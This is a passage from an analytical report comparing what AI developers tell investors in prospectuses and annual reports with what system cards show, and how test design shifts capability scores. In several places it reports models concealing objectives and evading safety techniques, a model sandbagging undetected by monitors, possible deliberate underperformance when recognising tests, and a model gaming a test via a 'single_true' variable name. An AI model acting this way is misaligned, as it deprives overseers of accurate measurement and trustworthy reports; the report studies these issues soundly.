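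| The same kind of document from other companies | Claims vary with each company's interests | Claims and wording are much alike | Claims vary with the views of each company's leaders |
| What is missing | Results that would hurt the company with that audience | Whole topics that the form does not ask about, whether flattering or not | Little that the company's leaders think important |
| Leaked or confidential documents | They contradict the public ones | They differ in detail and tone but agree on the facts | They make the same claims |
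| Conduct | The company drops a claim once acting on it becomes expensive | No clear prediction | The company gives up revenue to act on its claims |

Comparing companies is the easiest of these tests, and it already explains some vague language. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) found that broad boilerplate about AI was common in the annual SEC reports of every group of companies it studied. Meta, for example, warned that "there can be no assurance" that AI would benefit its business. We can learn almost nothing about one developer's motives from a sentence that appears in hundreds of filings. A specific admission is more informative, such as a Blackstone infrastructure fund's statement that it could not fully validate how AI turns inputs into outputs.

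If a company holds back a model that it calls dangerous, it loses sales, which suggests that it believes its own warning. But if the announcement also impresses investors, the company may gain as much from the delay as it loses. A delay that it never publicised would be much stronger evidence that it believes the model is dangerous.

The best test of selective silence would need records that outsiders don't have. Ding suggests comparing voluntary public warnings with a complete set of confidential test results held by an oversight body. If advanced labs' dangerous findings were missing from the public record more often than other labs' were, that would suggest strategic withholding. The summaries that California and New York require are a start, but they are not complete logs, and companies choose what to include. A switch from voluntary to compulsory reporting would offer another test, because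 findings that labs had withheld would then appear. Even then, a company that knew it had to report everything might stop running the tests most likely to produce bad news.

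## What prospectuses and fundraising documents say

Two developers of leading AI models, Anthropic and SpaceX (which owns xAI), published registration statements in 2026. In these documents, they told the general public about the dangers of AI, subject to Section 11 liability. OpenAI was still preparing its offering documents in September, so most of what it tells investors is private. Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta have reported to shareholders every year since long before they built large AI models.

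### Anthropic's risk factors

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26, devotes 93 of its 335 pages to risk factors by Ortutay's count. SpaceX devoted 38 of more than 250 pages to them. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counted 69,800 words in Anthropic's risk section, against 50,400 for the quantum-computing company Quantinuum and 15,600 for Meta. A long risk section is weak evidence that a product is dangerous, since Quantinuum's is also long and hardly anyone expects quantum computers to threaten humanity. Jay Ritter, a University of Florida professor who studies stock market listings, also notes in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies going public commonly list a sprawling set of risks.

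Anthropic warns in its S-1 that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and acknowledges that the concern exists "within our organization" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It also gives reasons why it might fail to prevent the harm. Its models might be misaligned, meaning that they pursue aims their developers did not intend, and might act on those aims at scale without human involvement. The models write a growing share of the company's code and do some of its safety research, so a misaligned model could damage that work. A flaw in one version of Claude could also pass into later versions and become hard to detect, according to a passage quoted in *Anthropic’s IPO statement* (Carpenter, 2026).

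Most of these warnings use "could" or "may", but since the Alphabet and Facebook rulings, the most informative sentences in a risk section are those where a company admits that something has already happened. Nolan reports two such admissions. Anthropic writes that its models have become better at evading some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how aligned they are "may decline as a result". This is a capability claim that a safety researcher would learn from.

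The other admission is vaguer. Anthropic writes that "bad actors have already conducted high-profile cyberattacks" using AI, but does not identify whose AI in that sentence. Ortutay notes that in September Anthropic had announced blocking attempts to use its own models for cyberattacks, surveillance and research that could have led to biological weapons. An investor who read only the sentence about cyberattacks might think the problem lay with other companies' products.

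Anthropic also warns that a catastrophic incident might exceed the capacity of any single insurer and "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate". Insurers worldwide have paid out more than $100 billion for natural disasters in each of several recent years, so Anthropic must have in mind a disaster far larger than the $1 billion in property damage that counts as catastrophic under the California and New York laws. The warning contains no estimate of how likely such a disaster is.

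The company has amended the filing at least twice. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated November 2, mainly added third-quarter accounts. Revenue rose to $17.0 billion from $11.6 billion in the second quarter, while an operating profit of $974 million became a loss of $567 million. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, also found a new risk factor, in which Anthropic said it now expected that it might "imminently" reach a threshold that its own safety framework sets for AI that speeds up AI progress. The original filing was only a week old, which suggests that the company bases at least some of the risk section on its internal estimates rather than just copying it from a template.

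A second amendment on November 10 set the price at $70 to $78 a share. At that price, the 825 million shares on offer would cost investors between $58 billion and $64 billion.

### The founders' letter and the pitch

Elsewhere in the filing, Anthropic presents the abilities that make its models dangerous as a reason to buy the shares. *Anthropic is not pitching Normal Technology* (Turner, 2026) collects passages on biology from the founders' letter and the rest of the document. Anthropic believes AI "will profoundly accelerate" medicine and might cure cancer, Alzheimer's disease and the major infectious diseases. The company also reports that Claude has already discovered a "molecular machine".

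The company hedges its discovery more heavily than its forecast of cures. It says the molecular machine "might have the potential" to become a biotechnology tool, "perhaps for gene editing". This makes sense under securities law, even though the discovery has been made and the cures have not. A shareholder can have an expert check whether a molecule works as described, whereas the sentence about cures is an opinion that begins with "we believe".

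The letter and the risk factors also treat safeguards differently. In the passages that Turner quotes, Anthropic writes that it has "strict guardrails" designed to block misuse, for example by people who want to make biological weapons. In the risk factors, it warns that its business could be damaged if those guardrails fail. Both statements can be true, because the first describes what the guardrails are intended to do. Investors can't learn from either statement how often the guardrails work, which is the first number a safety researcher would ask for.

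Anthropic admits in its pitch, as few companies would, that pursuing profit works "to some degree" against preventing AI's harms to outsiders. It is a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' profits. A trust whose members have no financial stake generally chooses most of the board, and the founders control 50.1% of the votes on other matters put to stockholders. Investors therefore have fair warning that Anthropic might give up revenue for safety and that outside shareholders could do little about it. They can't tell from the public purpose how much revenue the company would give up.

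### What Anthropic's staff had said in September

Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, quit in September and accused frontier labs of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, a colleague who works on alignment, then put the chance of human extinction above 10%. Hubinger also said that there is no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

The State of AI, a website covering the industry, treated these statements as a problem for lawyers, because securities law is written on the assumption that the worst outcome is financial. Lawyers could argue that a warning of human extinction is more material than any earlier risk factor, or that it is a "category error" and doesn't belong in a filing. The site predicted that Anthropic would describe the danger as regulatory exposure, reputational damage and legal liability.

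The prediction was about half right. Anthropic did name the danger to humanity directly, as Reuters had reported on September 29 that it would (quoted in Reece 2026). But the warnings around it follow the expected pattern. Anthropic warns, for example, that if models develop too fast for it to put safety measures in place, the result could be more safety incidents, regulatory intervention or reputational harm, any of which "could adversely affect our business".

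| Subject | In the registration statement | In public, from Anthropic's staff |
|---|---|---|
| Danger to humanity | Advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks"; the warning gives no probability | Dario Amodei, the chief executive, puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%; Hubinger puts extinction above 10% |
| Alignment | The ability to measure it may decline | Hubinger says there is no plan yet for superintelligence |
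| Speed of progress | The company may not notice a significant acceleration until after it has happened | Amodei said in September that AI might be able to direct agents to take over the internet within six to 12 months |
| Autonomy | Systems are becoming more autonomous and acting with less human oversight | Amodei describes future AI that works alone for weeks, in millions of copies |

The last entry comes from *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei's essay about what he calls powerful AI. He describes a system whose copies absorb information and act at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Developers could run millions of copies on the computers used to train it, based on the size he projects for those clusters by about 2027. The filing includes the same general idea without the figures. This row is only a loose comparison, because Amodei was writing about a future system and the risk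 factors also cover current models.

None of the rows contains a contradiction. Anthropic doesn't tell investors that the danger is remote or that it has solved alignment. But its warning to them is weaker because it doesn't include a probability. "Could pose existential risks" could mean a chance of one in a million or one in four, and an investor would presumably want to know which the chief executive believes.

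### Candour or reassurance?

Reuters called the warning in Anthropic's filing extraordinary for a company that hopes to profit from the technology, and Mills called the filing's risk factors the wildest in the history of stock market listings. Both treat the filing as unusually candid. Mowshowitz disagrees. He writes that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and that Anthropic treats most alignment problems as ordinary engineering.

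The main passage supports him. In it, Anthropic warns of danger particularly if advanced systems "were misused" or "allowed to operate with a high degree of autonomy". The sentence doesn't specify who would allow that autonomy, although in many cases it would be Anthropic. The company's more specific admissions, about models that conceal their objectives and work on their own successors, come in separate passages about measurement and internal use, so readers have to connect them to the warning themselves.

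Mowshowitz also thinks that Anthropic plays down how much it would sacrifice for safety. He takes the filing to mean that the company will accept outside evaluators on its premises but won't slow down unless the whole industry does. A company would write this if it wanted to reassure shareholders, but also if it sincerely believed that a slowdown by one developer achieves little. Economists' models of competing labs support that belief.

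A third reading is that the warnings serve to deter unsuitable investors. Lee, in *Anthropic's 'anti-sell' S-1 on Businessweek Daily*, compares the filing to a recruitment pitch written to put off people who would be a poor fit. Shareholders who buy after reading 93 pages of warnings will find it harder to complain later that the company put safety ahead of profit, or to sue under Section 11 over dangers they knew about when they bought. This gives Anthropic a reason to include extreme warnings whether or not its executives believe them.

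Overall, Anthropic is candid in the filing about what could go wrong but gives investors very little information about how likely it is. This is partly because Item 105 requires companies to discuss material risks but not to give probabilities. The rule would still have allowed Anthropic to include Amodei's estimate, which he has already given in public. Chakravorti, who complains that the filing neglects everyone except investors, wants AI companies to write a second prospectus for the public.

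### SpaceX's prospectus on xAI

SpaceX bought xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, in February 2026 and published its own registration statement in May, much of which covers rockets and satellites. The AI unit, which also includes the social network X, brought in $818 million in the first quarter of 2026. That was about a third less than Twitter alone used to bring in each quarter, according to Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026). SpaceX as a whole lost $4.9 billion in 2025 on revenue of $18.67 billion. It hoped for a valuation of $1.75 trillion, which depends on what investors think its technology will do later.

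In its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), SpaceX tells investors not to place "undue reliance" on its estimates of future market size, and names 41 outside sources for its industry data. The sources cover subjects such as satellites, broadband, shipping and the price of computer chips. None is a test of an AI model. Market research would not normally include one, but this means an investor could study the basis for SpaceX's market estimates in detail without learning anything about what Grok can do.

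The warnings about Grok mostly concern offensive output. The chatbot has a "Spicy" mode for images and an "Unhinged" mode for voice, both with fewer filters. SpaceX describes them as "more candid, direct, or less reserved", wording that would also suit an advertisement (quoted in PC Gamer's *SpaceX has listed Grok's 'spicy' mode as a risk*). It then lists what they might produce, including nonconsensual or exploitative imagery, misinformation and infringements of intellectual property (reproduced by the regulatory news service MLex).

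SpaceX had to describe events as well as possible risks, because authorities in several countries were already investigating sexually abusive images made with xAI's tools. It told investors that agencies were "actively investigating" and that it might lose access to some markets, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. *SpaceX Listed Grok’s ‘Spicy’ Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing* adds that the company had set aside $530 million by December 2025 for possible litigation losses. Perhaps only part of this relates to Grok, but a reserve is still better evidence than a warning because the company has to charge it against its profits.

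Shareholder groups complained about omissions from SpaceX's IPO filing. SOC Investment Group, which works with union pension funds, objected in a letter that the filing didn't mention a March post in which Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, wrote that xAI was "being rebuilt from the foundations up" after a series of staff departures, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions*. SOC argued that a company in that condition might need an impairment test, an accounting check on whether an asset is still worth what its owner paid. In its risk factors, SpaceX had acknowledged only that integrating acquired businesses is "inherently complex, costly and time-consuming".

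This is clearly an omission under the definitions used here. Musk described the state of xAI more frankly to his followers than SpaceX did to buyers of its shares, and the two descriptions came within about two months of each other. The post was public, so few professional investors can have missed it, and leaving it out of the document probably harmed the document as a record more than it harmed investors financially. The post was also about the company's organisation. It may imply that Grok had fallen behind, but Musk didn't say by how much or on which tasks.

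Investor groups have also accused SpaceX of writing almost nothing about biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control over AI. The passages that journalists quote are consistent with this, since they deal with images, insults and lawsuits. SpaceX does name California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act as regulatory risks for xAI. Legislators passed both laws because they feared the kinds of catastrophe that the investor groups list, but in that passage SpaceX tells investors about the cost of the laws rather than about those dangers.

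Musk has repeatedly said that AI has a 10% to 20% chance of destroying humanity, which is close to Amodei's range. If registration statements reflected chief executives' sincere beliefs, SpaceX's and Anthropic's would contain similar warnings. Legal requirements don't explain the difference either, because Item 105 and Section 11 apply to both companies. Two explanations remain. AI is only part of SpaceX's business, so its lawyers had less reason to dwell on it. Anthropic also presents itself to customers and recruits as the careful developer, so a warning about extinction suits its reputation but would not suit SpaceX's.

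### Private fundraising: Anthropic in 2023 and OpenAI

A registration statement comes late in a company's life and is heavily edited. Pitch decks for private investors are usually much bolder. In April 2023, TechCrunch reported on a leaked deck from Anthropic, then two years old, which hoped to raise as much as $5 billion. Anthropic planned to build a model called "Claude-Next" that would be ten times more capable than the strongest AI at the time, at a cost of $1 billion over 18 months. It wrote that such models could "begin to automate large portions of the economy", and that the companies that trained the best ones in 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up.

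The claim about capability can't be checked, because there is no agreed way to measure whether one model is ten times as capable as another. A court would probably treat it as puffery. Anthropic's estimate of the computing needed was more precise, at about 10^25 operations. California's lawmakers later set the threshold for a "frontier developer" at ten times that amount. If anything, the plan underestimated how large models would become and how much money would be involved. By the time of its registration statement, Anthropic had raised $141 billion, according to Mowshowitz, and it has since reported commitments of about $895 billion, nearly all for computing.

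The forecast said only that automation "could begin", and something like it has begun, at least in programming. The company now tells investors that its models write a large share of its own code. Kedrosky (2026), in *Post-Noise Notes on the Anthropic S-1*, expects the company's growth to slow as what he calls the coding era ends. It is debatable whether software counts as a large portion of the economy.

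The forecast of an unbeatable lead looks wrong so far. Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic struggled against OpenAI and others in the third quarter of 2026, when its models were relatively weaker in practice. In its registration statement, Anthropic treats competition as a serious threat. The two documents conflict, but they were written three and a half years apart, and Anthropic had reason to change its mind in that time. The change is also convenient, because claiming that nobody can catch up helps a small company raise money privately but would be dangerous in a prospectus. The available evidence doesn't show whether Anthropic changed its mind or adapted its claims to its audience.

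By contrast, OpenAI's website used to warn private investors that they might lose everything and should view the investment "in the spirit of a donation". The notice, taken from the operating agreement of OpenAI's for-profit company, explained that money might not play the same role in a world with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The warning assumed that OpenAI would succeed in building AGI, which is about as strong a capability claim as a company can make, but it promised investors nothing they could sue over.

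A public listing would force OpenAI to be more specific. Semafor reported in September that the law firms Cooley and Wachtell were working on the offering, and asked how they would word the risk to civilisation. The lawyers will be able to draw on Anthropic's filing. If the warnings in the two filings are nearly identical, that would be evidence that the wording follows convention rather than what the companies believe.

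### The annual reports of Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta

The three publicly traded developers describe AI to shareholders in much plainer terms than some of their leaders use elsewhere. In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, and Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientist.

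The risk factors in their employers' annual reports cover more familiar problems. Alphabet has listed harmful content, inaccuracy, discrimination, intellectual property infringement, privacy and cybersecurity. Microsoft has warned of flawed algorithms, biased data, offensive or illegal output, and incidents that might harm "individuals, customers, or society". Harm to "society" could include a catastrophe, but an investor would not learn from that word that two senior executives had compared AI to nuclear war.

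Google DeepMind's researchers are far more direct with a technical audience. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, published in April 2025, they said it was plausible that developers would build powerful AI by 2030, and gave the permanent destruction of humanity as an example of severe harm. Alphabet owns the laboratory and presumably knew of the paper. Its annual report doesn't contradict the paper, since the report lists business risks rather than making forecasts. But a shareholder who relied on the annual report wouldn't know that the company's own researchers had published these views.

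Meta's statements to the public and to investors are the closest in time. On July 30, 2025, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published a letter saying that superintelligence "is now in sight" and that Meta's AI systems had begun to improve themselves. He told analysts much the same on an earnings call that day. But in its annual reports, Meta warns that there is no assurance AI will benefit the business at all. These statements are compatible, because Meta could build a superintelligent system and lose money on it. The legal safe harbour for forecasts also covered the earnings call, which helps explain how a chief executive can be so confident in front of investors.

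Zuckerberg publicly acknowledged in the same letter that superintelligence would "raise novel safety concerns", but he gave the danger only two sentences in a text mostly about personal freedom and creativity.

It is hard to identify a single Microsoft position on general AI because its leaders say such different things in public. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, said in a February 2025 podcast interview that a company announcing it has reached AGI is doing "nonsensical benchmark hacking". Nine months later Mustafa Suleyman, who runs the company's AI division, set up a team to build superintelligence that would stay under human control. Microsoft's lawyers can avoid choosing between these views by writing about biased data instead.

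The leaders of these three companies hold quite different views, but their annual reports read alike, which suggests the similarity comes from convention. Annual reports are also easier to leave unchanged than a prospectus, because the company isn't normally selling new shares with them and Section 11 doesn't apply to the report on its own. Lawyers update the previous year's text, which was about content moderation and privacy.

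### Do investors weigh catastrophic risk?

Anthropic's warnings didn't prevent the sale. By late November, Anthropic was a "$1 trillion public company" (Nolan, 2026, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*). The price range did imply a value well below the $2 trillion that some people had suggested weeks before (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic sets IPO range valuing it at up to $1.4 trillion*). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Sets a $70 to $78 Price Range* (2026) calculates a lower figure still, between $916 billion and $1.24 trillion, depending on the price and on whether one counts shares promised to employees. AI stocks were falling generally at the time, so we can't tell from these figures whether investors feared a catastrophe or an overpriced market.

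Analysts wrote mostly about subjects other than safety. Kedrosky's five lessons from the filing concern the interest Anthropic earns on its $112 billion in cash, the durability of its growth, shareholders' lack of control, the company's next phase and the slowdown in coding. Before the filing, PitchBook (2026) scored the company on several dimensions and linked its risk premium, the extra return investors demand for holding a risky asset, to dependence on suppliers after 2029. It gave governance 8.0 and expected the filing to move that score to between 5.5 and 8.5. Safety may matter indirectly here, since the trust that elects most of Anthropic's directors exists to protect the company's mission. PitchBook's questions about the trust were whether it would keep its status and who would control the votes.

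Traders on prediction markets, where people bet on future events, lowered their estimate of Anthropic's value by about 4% after news of its third-quarter revenue, according to Mowshowitz. He adds that they already knew the company had been through a difficult period.

Investors might be rational to ignore the risk of extinction. Suppose a share in an AI company and a government bond will each be worth $100 if humanity survives. A 10% chance of extinction lowers the expected value of both to $90, so it gives investors no reason to sell the share and buy the bond. A 10% chance of an accident that ruins the company but not the government would instead lower the share's expected value to $90 and leave the bond's at $100. Share prices should respond to lawsuits, government bans and limited accidents, but hardly at all to the risk of extinction, the outcome that Hubinger and Amodei fear most.

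Interest rates are a better guide to what investors expect from AI. People who expect to die soon or become very rich have less reason to save, so borrowers have to offer higher rates to attract money. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish made this argument in 2023 and concluded from low long-term rates that investors expected neither catastrophe nor explosive growth from AI in the following 30 years.

Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, examined US bond yields around major model releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields fell on average and stayed lower for weeks. In the paper's simple model, a fall means that investors had become less hopeful about growth, or thought extreme outcomes, good or bad, were less likely. Either way, bond buyers didn't behave as if each new model made the end of the world more likely. Those releases came well before the current generation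 of models, and before any developer had mentioned that possibility in a prospectus.

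## What system cards say, and how test conditions change the answer

To say in a system card that a model is below a capability threshold, a developer has to choose which danger to consider, which test to use as a proxy for it, how much effort to put into testing and what score counts as dangerous. It then has to combine several scores into one judgement. At each step, the developer can make the model look more or less capable without writing anything false.

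### How a developer reaches "below the threshold"

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) treats the model as "High" but not "Critical" in biology and chemistry, and gives a cut-off and a score for every biology test behind that decision. Under OpenAI's safety framework, a model is High if it can give novices meaningful help with making a known threat. It is Critical if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or do all the engineering without a human.

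OpenAI can't let novices try to build a weapon, so it has to guess what stops them today. It thinks a main obstacle is laboratory skill, especially know-how that nobody writes down, and its tests for the High level measure that skill. If the main obstacle is instead buying the materials, a high score will overstate the danger. Google also relies on expert judgement. In its safety report on Gemini 3 Pro, it calls its estimates of harm "highly uncertain" because there is little historical data.

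To test for Critical capability, OpenAI asks the model to predict the results of laboratory experiments. The four tests cover how well variants of a virus shell package DNA, how mutations change a human protein, which bat coronaviruses can enter which mammals' cells, and how a virus that infects bacteria evolves. OpenAI deliberately chose experiments that are only loosely related to weapons, so it has to infer the model's dangerous skills from its harmless ones.

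Tests also become less useful over time. OpenAI retired two of its earlier Critical tests and added three new ones. In one of the retired tests, the model had to identify which of five candidate proteins bound to a target, and it was not supposed to know that only one did. Some interim versions of the model worked this out from a variable whose name included "single_true".

Elicitation is the effort testers make to bring out the most a model can do. OpenAI trains its models to refuse dangerous questions, and a refusal normally counts as a wrong answer. OpenAI therefore publishes a second score that counts refusals as correct, which gives an upper limit on what the model could score if it didn't refuse.

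| Test of laboratory skill | Cut-off for High | Astra's plain score | Score counting refusals as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| Errors in published protocols | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

The adjustment raises Astra's score above the cut-off on the tacit-knowledge test. The test has 60 questions, so the two scores are consistent with 38 correct answers and 16 refusals. The non-profit SecureBio, which also tested Astra, leaves refused questions out of its scores instead. By that method Astra would score 38 out of 44, or 86%, also above the cut-off. A developer that published only the unadjusted score could truthfully have reported a result below the cut-off.

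For the Critical tests, OpenAI also used versions of Astra that it had not trained to refuse. On the three new tests, such a version did better than the ordinary model on two and worse on the third, which involved a human protein, so a model without refusal training doesn't always score higher. OpenAI describes all its results as a "lower bound" because better prompts, longer runs or extra training might improve performance.

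A model might also deliberately underperform in tests. When OpenAI instructed Astra to do this, it could do so without the company's monitors noticing. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, shows more signs of recognising when it is being tested and did slightly worse on the High-level biology tests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, worries that it may have underperformed deliberately, although he says this reflects his general concern about deliberate underperformance more than these particular scores.

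OpenAI set most of the cut-offs for High at the score of an expert who does better than 80% of other experts. The Critical tests have no such human baseline. OpenAI writes that setting a cut-off for each of the three new tests "is difficult". It relied on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts.

| Critical test | Preliminary cut-off | Astra's best score |
|---|---|---|
| Virus shell packaging | 0.600 | 0.528 |
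| Human protein function | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Coronavirus cell entry | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Virus evolution (lower is better) | 9.40 | 12.58 |

Astra would have crossed the first cut-off if OpenAI had set it 12% lower. It would have crossed the other three only if they had been easier by about a third or more. Small changes to the cut-offs therefore wouldn't change the result. It depends much more on whether predicting these experiments is closely related to designing a pathogen.

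Astra passed three of the four High tests once OpenAI adjusted for refusals, and OpenAI concluded that it should "precautionarily" treat the model as High. Astra passed none of the Critical tests, so OpenAI concluded that it was not Critical. OpenAI gives no general rule for how many tests a model must pass, so readers can't tell what it would have decided if Astra had passed two of the High tests.

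OpenAI also didn't cite SecureBio's results in its reasoning about Critical, although they appear in the same card. SecureBio found that Astra was the first model it had tested to generate designable proteins within the task's limits on time and computing. A version without biological safeguards reproduced AI models from published biology papers at 83% of their original performance, up from 69% for OpenAI's previous model. Both tasks involve more independent work than predicting the outcome of an experiment, though neither result shows that Astra can design a pathogen.

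Safety frameworks leave companies a lot of discretion. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many thresholds used subjective words such as "severe". In the more recent 2026 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, Google still aims to identify the capability levels at which a model "could pose severe risk". The scores measure what companies wrote down, so a company might be more careful in practice than its framework suggests.

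### Two scores that rose when the test changed

In 2025, critics reviewed the evaluation reports of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and concluded that the results mostly didn't support the companies' claims of safety. OpenAI had reported that its o3 model matched or beat experts on three of four biology tests, but hadn't explained why it still judged o3 to be below its "High" capability threshold. Google DeepMind had published six multiple-choice results for Gemini 2.5 Pro without comparing them with human scores. Anthropic had listed many results for Claude Sonnet 4 without making clear which of them determined its conclusion about safety.

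The critics also thought that poor elicitation made models look weaker than they were. On Google DeepMind's only test of AI research, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about 0.15 with one attempt. The company later recalculated the score to allow several attempts, which raised it to about 0.72. That spring Google also relabelled the versions of the model in its card, so a reader comparing documents could easily have mistaken the higher score for a better model.

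Extra attempts can make this much difference without the model learning anything. If a model passes a test 15% of the time and each attempt is independent, it has a 73% chance of passing at least once in eight attempts. Real attempts are rarely independent, because a model tends to fail repeatedly on the same hard problems. On SRE-Bench, a test of analysing software without its source code, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of tasks in one attempt. It solved 68.7% within four attempts, compared with the 96% expected if the attempts had been independent.

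The number of attempts a test should allow depends on the danger being tested. A hacker can run an attack and see whether it works, so the best of several attempts is a fair measure. A novice following laboratory instructions can't easily tell which of ten answers is correct, so the first answer matters more.

The other score comes from a set of hacking tests that Meta published in 2024. Meta's best reported result on one type of memory bug was 5%. A few months later, Google's Project Zero security team gave models a debugger, more room to reason, repeated attempts and a tool for running code, and the best result rose to 100%. The gap shows that Meta's set-up could not rule out an ability that other researchers found easily. It doesn't show that Meta had understated the ability of its own Llama models, because Project Zero tested models from OpenAI and Google. Even the critics who cited the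 result didn't think the model was dangerous at hacking.

Google in effect conceded the point about attempts when it recalculated its score. Anthropic had faced a similar comparison on a set of AI research tasks. The testing organisation METR got 0.51 from an older Claude model, while Anthropic got 0.24 from a newer one. Anthropic had already noted that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's, but it didn't explain the gap.

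OpenAI's cards have improved since then. For GPT-6 Astra, it published cut-offs, refusal adjustments and the faults of retired tests, none of which readers could count on seeing in 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the tests that inform each threshold decision from those it calls "informational". This answers the complaint that nobody could tell which results mattered, but it also lets OpenAI add a new test as informational without saying what score would worry it. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes several such exploratory tests, including one, based on 21 unpublished results from seven academics, in which the model predicts which hypotheses an experiment will support.

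Outside testing has also become more detailed. For SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), testers had access to the model from October 26 and delivered their final report on November 13, four days before the model's release. They found no distinct step change in its biological capabilities. However, an early version, tested with its external filters off, rarely refused requests for help evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused all of them. The versions with full safeguards had refused throughout, so customers would have had some protection even without this change.

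### Late and missing cards

An outsider can't question a threshold judgement until the company publishes it. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, Google promised to publish its models' capabilities and limitations, but on March 25, 2025, it made an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro available without a model card. When Fortune (2025) asked about this, a Google DeepMind spokesperson said the company had tested the model before release and a report was "forthcoming". Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) appeared about three weeks after the release, on April 16, but the report on dangerous capabilities was still "coming soon". The longer technical report, Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025), followed in June.

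Critics called the April card meagre. According to Fortune, Meta's card for Llama 4 was similar in length and detail, and safety experts criticised that too. Meta said it had tested Llama 4 for help with biological threats and hacking, but didn't publish the results. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that month without a safety report, saying the model was "not a frontier model". That argument is reasonable if a stronger model has already had the same tests, but accepting it lets a company decide which of its models need a public report. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a card and published one about six weeks later.

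Practice has improved since. Mowshowitz credits Google with publishing the card and safety results for Gemini 3 along with the model. OpenAI and Anthropic now routinely publish cards on launch day, and since January, California law has required large developers to publish a report by the time they release a model. A card may still not cover every version of a model. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, for example, didn't cover the more powerful GPT-5.4 Pro.

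Companies now also edit their cards after publication. Anthropic corrected its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 two days after the launch. OpenAI revised Astra's scores on a health test 19 days after release because it had configured the test wrongly. Both companies listed the changes publicly, which makes the corrections easier to trust, but anyone comparing launch-day documents still has to check which version they are reading.

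### Launch announcements and system cards

A launch announcement is for customers, investors and journalists, so one might expect a company to report a model's best performance there and results from a weaker set-up in the system card. OpenAI published its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, on the same day as the model's card. Anthropic also published an announcement alongside the card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

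The Google comparison is looser because the two documents describe different models. *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced Google's strongest model in October, while the *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (Google, 2026) dates from February. The comparison can show how Google words each kind of document, but not whether it describes the same model differently in each.

| Model and subject | Launch announcement | System card |
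|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra: ExploitBench, which tests turning known software flaws into attacks | A "perfect score of 100%" without production safeguards | 100%, pooling five attempts at each flaw; the model had source code and debugging tools; the score may be inflated |
| GPT-6 Astra: SRE-Bench | 88.0% in one attempt, 99.2% within four | The text highlights 99.2% within four |
| GPT-6 Astra: biology | Tests of usefulness to researchers | Tests related to biological threats; the model is treated as High |
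| Fable 5 and Mythos 5: misaligned behaviour | "Low", and similar to an earlier model | The full assessment |
| Fable 5: commercial tasks | A customer calls it "state of the art" on a coding test | Anthropic identifies the effort setting that gave the best result in a business simulation |
| Google: overall wording | Gemini 4 Carbon has "state-of-the-art cybersecurity and long horizon capabilities" | Gemini 3.1 Pro is Google's "most advanced model for complex tasks" |

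OpenAI reported the same scores for the two hacking tests in the card as in the announcement, without using a weaker set-up for either. For SRE-Bench, it gave the more flattering score more prominence in the card's text. Most of what the card adds is reasons to doubt the scores. On ExploitBench, OpenAI warns that Astra's training data may have included old software flaws. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then used a different one recalled from training. OpenAI mentions the concern in the announcement too, but only after presenting the 100% score in the opening paragraph.

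OpenAI got that score by testing Astra without its production safeguards. The released version refuses to write working attacks for software flaws, so customers couldn't get the same performance. OpenAI explains this further down in the announcement.

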